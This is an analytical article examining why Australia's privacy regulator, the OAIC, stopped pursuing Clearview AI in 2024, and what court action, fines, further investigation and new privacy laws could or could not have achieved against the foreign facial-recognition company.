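The OAIC could have taken Clearview to court in 2024, and it had good evidence that the company had broken the law. It had much less chance of making Clearview obey a judgment or pay a fine, and the European regulators that fined the company have achieved little by doing so. But the OAIC also had cheaper options that did not depend on an American court, and its decision not to use them is harder to defend than its decision not to sue.

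### Enforcing the determination

Rita Matulionyte, an associate professor of law at Macquarie University, called the OAIC's decision "disappointing" in an article for The Conversation that Startup Daily republished in August 2024. She pointed out that the regulator could have gone to court to enforce the determination but chose not to.

The OAIC could have asked a court to enforce the determination, but section 55A of the Privacy Act makes this slow. The court has to consider afresh whether the organisation interfered with anyone's privacy, not just whether it obeyed, although it may take the Commissioner's reasons and the documents she relied on as evidence. The OAIC would therefore have had to prove its case for a third time, and Clearview could have argued again that it had no Australian link. The tribunal's 2023 ruling would not have bound the judge, who could have rejected the interpretation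 of the Act that the OAIC had won.

The section helped the OAIC in one respect, because it allows a court to make orders if an organisation "has engaged" in a breach, even if the breach has ended. The lawyers' draft statement gave the lack of evidence of a current breach as a reason for stopping, but that would have mattered mainly when the court decided what to order. A judge might see little point in ordering Clearview to stop crawling Australian servers if it appeared to have stopped already, but that objection would not have applied to an order to delete the old pictures.

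The OAIC would first have had to serve court papers on a company in the United States. Its case against Facebook over the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained users' data, shows how long that can take. The OAIC sued in March 2020 and got permission the next month to serve Facebook's American parent company. Facebook challenged the permission, arguing much as Clearview later did that it did not carry on business in Australia, and the dispute lasted until March 2023. The two months mentioned in the OAIC's legal advice on Clearview seem to cover only the first step.

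If Clearview had instead ignored the case, the OAIC's estimated costs would have been less than half as high, and the regulator would probably have won quickly. But a company that does not turn up in court is unlikely to comply with the result.

### Seeking a fine

Matulionyte also complained that significant penalties for privacy breaches are very rare in Australia. The OAIC could have asked a court for a penalty under section 13G. At the time, a repeated interference with privacy was enough under that section, and the OAIC should have been able to show one because Clearview's crawler had copied faces automatically for years.

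The maximum penalty for a company was then A$2.22 million. For conduct from 13 December 2022 onwards, Parliament raised it to the greatest of A$50 million, three times the benefit the company gained from the breach, or 30 per cent of its adjusted turnover over the relevant period. Clearview said it had paused collection in October 2022 and then blocked Australian servers, so the OAIC would have had to disprove at least part of that account to seek the larger penalty for collecting images.

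Even the old maximum penalty could add up to a large sum, because it applies to each breach. In October 2025 the Federal Court fined Australian Clinical Labs, a pathology company, A$5.8 million over a cyberattack, the first civil penalty under the Act. The court counted a separate breach for each of at least 223,000 people whose information the company had failed to protect. The same method would give an extremely high maximum for Clearview, but a judge would impose only a tiny fraction of it.

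In August 2024, no court had yet imposed a penalty under the Privacy Act. A case against Clearview would have raised untested questions about penalties as well as a dispute over jurisdiction, and the company might not have taken part. Australian Clinical Labs was an easier first case because the company was Australian, admitted its breaches and agreed on the penalty.

The OAIC has six years from a breach to apply for a penalty. It can no longer seek one over the police trials of 2019 and 2020, but it has until October 2028 to seek one over the last images Clearview collected before the pause.

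### Would an American court have helped?

The committee that considered the Clearview case had a copy of *eSafety Commissioner v X Corp*, a Federal Court judgment from May 2024. The OAIC later released the judgment with its internal papers. The eSafety Commissioner is a separate Australian regulator that deals with harmful material online. In April 2024, her office told the social network X to take all reasonable steps to remove 65 posts containing a video of a man stabbing a bishop in a Sydney church.

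X agreed to block the posts for users with Australian IP addresses. The commissioner wanted X to hide them worldwide, because people in Australia could bypass the block with a VPN, which can make a user appear to be in another country. Justice Kennett granted a temporary injunction but in May refused to extend it. In his view, the law did not require X to remove the posts worldwide, since that would let an Australian official decide what people in other countries could see.

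He also considered whether the injunction could be enforced. Undisputed expert evidence was that an American court would be "highly unlikely" to enforce it. He wrote that courts "rightly hesitate to make orders that cannot be enforced" because such orders can bring the justice system into disrepute. The commissioner dropped the case in June.

This was a weaker precedent against suing Clearview than it first appears. The determination covered individuals in Australia, so enforcing it would not have required a court to control what Americans or Europeans could see. Clearview might have had to delete some of their pictures too, but only because it had not recorded which country each person was in. Kennett was also deciding on a temporary order, and he accepted that education and deterrence can matter in a final one. He thought an injunction was a poor way to hold X to account, but he did not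 think X should escape responsibility merely because an American court would not help.

A fine would have been no easier to enforce. New York, where Clearview is based, has a statute for recognising foreign money judgments, but it excludes fines and other penalties. The OAIC could have collected a penalty from assets in Australia, but Clearview had no office or customers there.

A judgment could still have been useful. Other companies would have learned whether a court agreed with the tribunal about crawlers, and Clearview would have found it harder to return to the Australian market. Those benefits might have justified the cost of an uncontested hearing, but they are a less convincing reason to pay for a contested one, especially as the OAIC probably could not have recovered its costs from Clearview even if it won.

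### A company that could not pay

Even Americans suing Clearview at home struggled to get money from it. On 21 June 2024, four days before the OAIC's committee met, Clearview settled a group of lawsuits that a federal court in Illinois had combined. An OAIC staff member summarised an Associated Press report of the deal for senior colleagues. Class members would receive a share of the company's potential value instead of cash. Lawyers estimated that share at more than US$50 million, of which about US$20 million would go to legal fees. Clearview admitted no liability and could continue to operate.

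The retired judge who mediated the settlement said there was "great uncertainty" whether Clearview could afford to reach the end of a trial, let alone pay a judgment. The OAIC's staff concluded that a regulator could not make a similar deal. A court can order a company to pay a penalty to the government, but the OAIC had no power to accept shares in Clearview on behalf of people in Australia. Accepting shares would not have been a good idea either, because the people whose faces Clearview had copied would then have profited from its growth.

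The American class action was one of the OAIC's published reasons for stopping, but that reason weakened in July 2026, when the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out the settlement. Law360's *7th Circ. Nixes Clearview AI Privacy Deal Over Class Rift* reports that the judges called the settlement's benefits "meager" and said a representative of the nationwide class should have agreed to the deal before the lower court approved it. Bilyk (2026), in *Clearview biometrics settlement tossed; Lawyers didn’t represent everyone involved, judges say*, reports that the judges thought the deal largely served to preserve the lawyers' chance of a large payment.

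A lawsuit in Illinois achieved more. Clearview settled it in 2022 by agreeing to stop selling database access to private businesses and individuals, though it could still sell to federal agencies and to local police outside Illinois. American courts can enforce such an agreement directly, but they probably would not have enforced the Australian determination.

### What did other regulators achieve?

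Several European regulators did what Matulionyte wanted and fined Clearview. Unlike the OAIC, they can impose fines themselves.

| Country | Fine | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | €20 million, 2022 | No known payment |
| UK | £7.5 million, May 2022 | A tribunal overturned it in 2023, and a higher tribunal revived the case in 2025 |
| Greece | €20 million, July 2022 | No known payment |
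| France | €20 million, October 2022 | The regulator added €5.2 million in 2023 because Clearview had not shown that it had complied |
| Netherlands | €30.5 million, September 2024 | Clearview did not lodge an objection and called the decision unenforceable |

The Austrian privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint against Clearview and its managers in October 2025, saying that European regulators had found no way to enforce their fines and bans. It hoped managers would take a criminal case more seriously because they could face personal consequences if they travelled to Europe. The Dutch regulator had also said it was examining whether it could hold the company's directors personally liable.

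The UK case is the closest comparison because it came out of the same joint investigation as the Australian determination. In October 2023 the First-tier Tribunal, which first hears such appeals, cancelled the fine and an enforcement notice. According to 11KBW's *Upper Tribunal hands down Clearview v ICO judgment*, the tribunal considered Clearview's activities to be within the territorial reach of European data protection law but outside the subjects it covers. The tribunal thought Clearview's work was beyond the UK regulator's jurisdiction because its customers were foreign police forces and government agencies.

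The OAIC closed its case in August 2024, while that ruling still stood, so the British example gave it little reason to expect that a fine would work. The ICO pursued its appeal and won on three of its four grounds in October 2025. In *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc (Privacy International intervening)* (2025), the Upper Tribunal sent the case back to have it decided whether Clearview had broken the law. It did not decide whether the £7.5 million fine should stand, as RPC's *US-based Clearview AI is caught by the reach of UK data protection* (2026) points out.

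Clearview then took the dispute to the Court of Appeal, which scheduled a hearing for 19–21 October 2026. The company argues that its software does not monitor people's behaviour and that an order to delete data could end its business, according to *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026). *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) reports the reply of the campaign group Privacy International that working for foreign police does not exempt a company from UK law. No judgment had been reported by early December.

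The UK's ICO persisted and won a binding ruling that British law can apply to companies like Clearview, though the Court of Appeal may reverse it. After more than four years, the ICO has received no payment. Slaughter and May's *London calling* says it is unsurprising that the ICO has recently tried to avoid such expensive appeals by settling with other companies. The OAIC made a similar judgment about resources, but it also gave up the chance of a court ruling that would bind others.

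### Could it have investigated further?

Senator David Shoebridge argued that the suspicion of continued scraping warranted an investigation. This criticism is stronger than the complaint about fines, because an investigation could have been useful even if no American court would enforce its result.

The regulator could perhaps have tested Clearview's claim to have blocked Australian servers, though it would have been difficult. Investigators could have put new photographs on a website hosted only in Australia and later asked someone with access to Clearview's software to search for them. A match would have been strong evidence that the crawler had visited the site, provided nobody had copied the pictures elsewhere. Finding no match would have proved little, since the crawler might have missed the site. The OAIC's lawyers may have had such problems in mind when they cited the limits of technology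 in their draft statement.

Checking the deletion would have been simpler. The OAIC could have written to Clearview demanding the overdue confirmation by a fixed date, then published the reply or reported that none had come. Its staff had discussed a similar letter. Taking these steps would not have forced Clearview to delete anything, but it would have given Shoebridge and the public a clearer answer about compliance than the August statement did.

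The OAIC could also have given a stronger warning to possible users in Australia. The lawyers' draft of 12 August urged the public, businesses and government agencies to be "very cautious" about companies offering such products. Kind's version of 19 August left this out. An Australian agency is much easier to regulate than Clearview, as the finding against the Australian Federal Police had shown. In 2021, Sweden's privacy regulator fined the Swedish police for using Clearview's software.

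### Was generative AI a better use of the OAIC's time?

In its *Statement on Clearview AI*, the OAIC called Clearview's practices "troubling" and said they were becoming more common because developers wanted data for generative AI. It pointed to a joint statement from August 2023, in which it and 11 other privacy regulators reminded social media companies and other websites that they had to take reasonable steps to protect people's information from unlawful scraping.

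A good argument for this approach is that a crawler can run from any country, but many of the pictures it collects are on a few large platforms that do business in Australia. If those platforms make scraping harder, they protect people from every scraper, including those regulators don't know about. But written rules alone are not enough, because the platforms' rules already banned scraping when Clearview built its database.

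Kind was also considering a case against Meta, which would be easier to pursue. In an internal note dated 3 July 2024, she set out options for a case and wrote that Meta had begun training its AI models on the personal information of Facebook and Instagram users, which might breach the Act's limits on using information for a new purpose. In October 2024 the OAIC published two sets of guidance, one for organisations that train generative AI models and one for those that use commercial AI products.

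In December 2024, Meta agreed to a A$50 million payment programme for Australian users to settle the OAIC's proceedings against Facebook over Cambridge Analytica. Meta is an American company like Clearview, but it had millions of Australian users and a large advertising business to protect. The settlement took more than four years, but it is good evidence that the OAIC can obtain money from a foreign company that wants to keep operating in Australia.

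Guidance is a poor substitute for enforcement against a scraper with no Australian customers, because such a company has little reason to read it. The outcome of the Clearview case also gave these companies reason to expect that the OAIC would eventually stop pursuing them. The OAIC could reasonably spend most of its money elsewhere, but it could still have written one more letter.

### Have stronger laws solved the problem?

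Matulionyte thought the case confirmed that Australian privacy law was weak. Parliament strengthened it in December 2024. A court can now fine a company up to A$3.3 million for an interference with privacy that is not serious, and the OAIC can issue on-the-spot fines, called infringement notices, for some smaller breaches. The OAIC has also gone to court more often. Besides the case against Australian Clinical Labs, it sued the health insurer Medibank in June 2024 and the telephone company Optus in August 2025.

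These changes address part of the criticism about weak powers and rare penalties, but they mainly help against companies with money in Australia. The OAIC still needs a court to impose the larger fines, and an American court still has no duty to enforce them.

Another part of the 2024 reforms may matter more for companies abroad. Since 10 June 2025, people have been able to sue over serious invasions of privacy that are intentional or reckless. American courts are generally more willing to recognise foreign judgments for compensation than foreign fines, so a successful claimant might be able to reach Clearview's assets in a way the OAIC can't. The claimant would still have to show that Clearview misused their information after the law took effect, and persuade an American court that the Australian court had jurisdiction over the company.

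Matulionyte also wanted specific rules on facial recognition and cited the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act as an example. Since February 2025 that law has banned AI systems that build facial recognition databases by untargeted scraping of images from the internet, which is close to what Clearview does. A similar ban in Australia would give the OAIC a simpler case to prove, because it would avoid arguments about whether a public photograph can be used without consent. The OAIC would still have to enforce the result against a company with nothing in Australia to seize.
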